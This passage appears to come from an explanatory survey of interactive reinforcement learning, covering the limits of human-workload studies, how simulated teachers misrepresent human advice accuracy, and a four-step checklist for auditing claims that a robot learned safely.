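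Workload questionnaires can be inconclusive or incomplete. In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026), people taught a robot to carry coffee across a table without spilling it or going too near people and electronics. They reported a low workload whichever way they taught, perhaps because they had no time pressure, so the study couldn't establish a difference. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) added its workload survey partway through, so the first three participants never filled it in. That study also repeated its training five times to allow for chance, but this measures only how much the learning algorithm's results vary, and more participants would be needed to measure how much people vary.

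### Why simulated teachers flatter a method

Most studies of interactive teaching use a program as the teacher. This is inexpensive and repeatable, and it lets researchers control how often the advice is right. But unlike a human teacher, the program answers instantly, never tires, and usually gets its advice from a solution to the task.

*Human Engagement Providing Evaluative and Informative Advice for Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2020) measured how people advise a learning agent. Twenty students taught an agent to drive an underpowered car out of a valley by rocking back and forth. Ten recommended the agent's next action, and the other ten judged its last one. All of them had heard the best strategy beforehand. They had half a second to respond at each step, but could adjust that time.

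People who recommended actions were about twice as accurate as those who judged them. A likely reason is that people respond late. The best action in this task is usually the same from one step to the next, so a late "left" is usually still correct, while a late "yes" applies to a different action, which may be wrong. Errors in recommendations were most common in the middle of the valley, where the best action changes. People who judged actions gave positive feedback 66% of the time.

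The difference in accuracy is very clear, but the study's claim that recommenders also took part in a larger share of steps has weaker support. The p-value for that result is 0.11, and the researchers set their significance threshold at 0.1146 instead of the usual 0.05. That threshold is exactly the p-value of another result they call significant.

*Persistent Rule-based Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2021) built simulated teachers with accuracy and availability taken from a human trial of the same task:

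| Simulated teacher | Accuracy | Share of steps with advice |
|---|---|---|
| Recommends actions, realistic | 94.9% | 47.3% |
| Judges actions, realistic | 48.5% | 26.9% |
| Either kind, idealised | 100% | 100% |

In policy shaping, for example, each label changes an action's weight by a factor of 4 if labels are 80% accurate. At 48.5% accuracy, the factor is 0.485/0.515, or about 0.94, so the labels carry almost no information. People would probably judge more accurately in a slower task, but a researcher can't assume 80% without measuring it.

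Realistic advice accuracy also changed which agent design worked. Even with about 95% of the advice right, an agent that stored every recommendation and always followed it did well for a few episodes and then got stuck. An agent that reused stored advice 80% of the time at first, and less after each episode, kept its early lead. When recommendations were right less than half the time, storing them did more harm than using each one once.

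The number of instructions can also be unrealistic. With the realistic teacher who recommended actions, the agent that forgot each recommendation received an average of 134,590 per experiment. At half a second each, a person would need almost 19 hours to give them. The agent that stored advice needed only 255, which would take about two minutes.

Even these simulated teachers make errors at random, whereas people's errors cluster where decisions are hardest. An agent that gets nineteen correct instructions on a straight road and a wrong one at the only turning can still go the wrong way. A better simulated teacher would delay its answers, repeat its errors in the same places and stop giving instructions after a few minutes.

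Simulation can also make a method look worse than it is. Krening and Feigh's simulated teacher gave advice at random times, so it let the agent walk into a wall for many episodes, which a person watching would have corrected. Simulated teachers can therefore test how a method responds to a known error rate, but finding out what the error rate will be requires human teachers.

### Auditing a claim of safe learning

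"The robot learned safely" can refer to many different results. An owner can check such a claim in four steps.

1. **Which model?** Find out where the transition probabilities came from and whether anyone compared them with the real floor, since a shield's guarantee depends on them. If the method uses no model, ask how the robot learned what was dangerous without doing it.
2. **Which labels?** Find out what counted as a violation and how the researchers detected it. If the shield and the violation counter use the same camera, a puddle that the camera misses will be missing from the results too. A separate sensor or a person should check a sample.
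3. **Which phase?** Count violations from the first move, including early runs for collecting data and choosing settings. Many studies report only the last part of training. Then test the final policy with the shield on and, in a simulator, with it off.
4. **Which probability?** Establish whether the figure applies to a move, an episode or the whole of training. A robot that is 99% safe in each episode has about a 99% chance of at least one violation in 500 episodes. A confidence limit also needs a fixed policy, because the risk changes while the robot learns.

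An invented claim that answers all four questions might read: "The shield's model assumed a dry floor, and we tested the robot on one. During all 500 training episodes, including those used to choose settings, the robot entered the puddle twice, according to a floor sensor that the shield didn't use. In 1,000 test episodes with the final policy and the shield on, it never entered the puddle, so with 95% confidence the risk on this floor is below about 0.3% per episode. In a simulator with the shield off, it entered the puddle in 4% of episodes."
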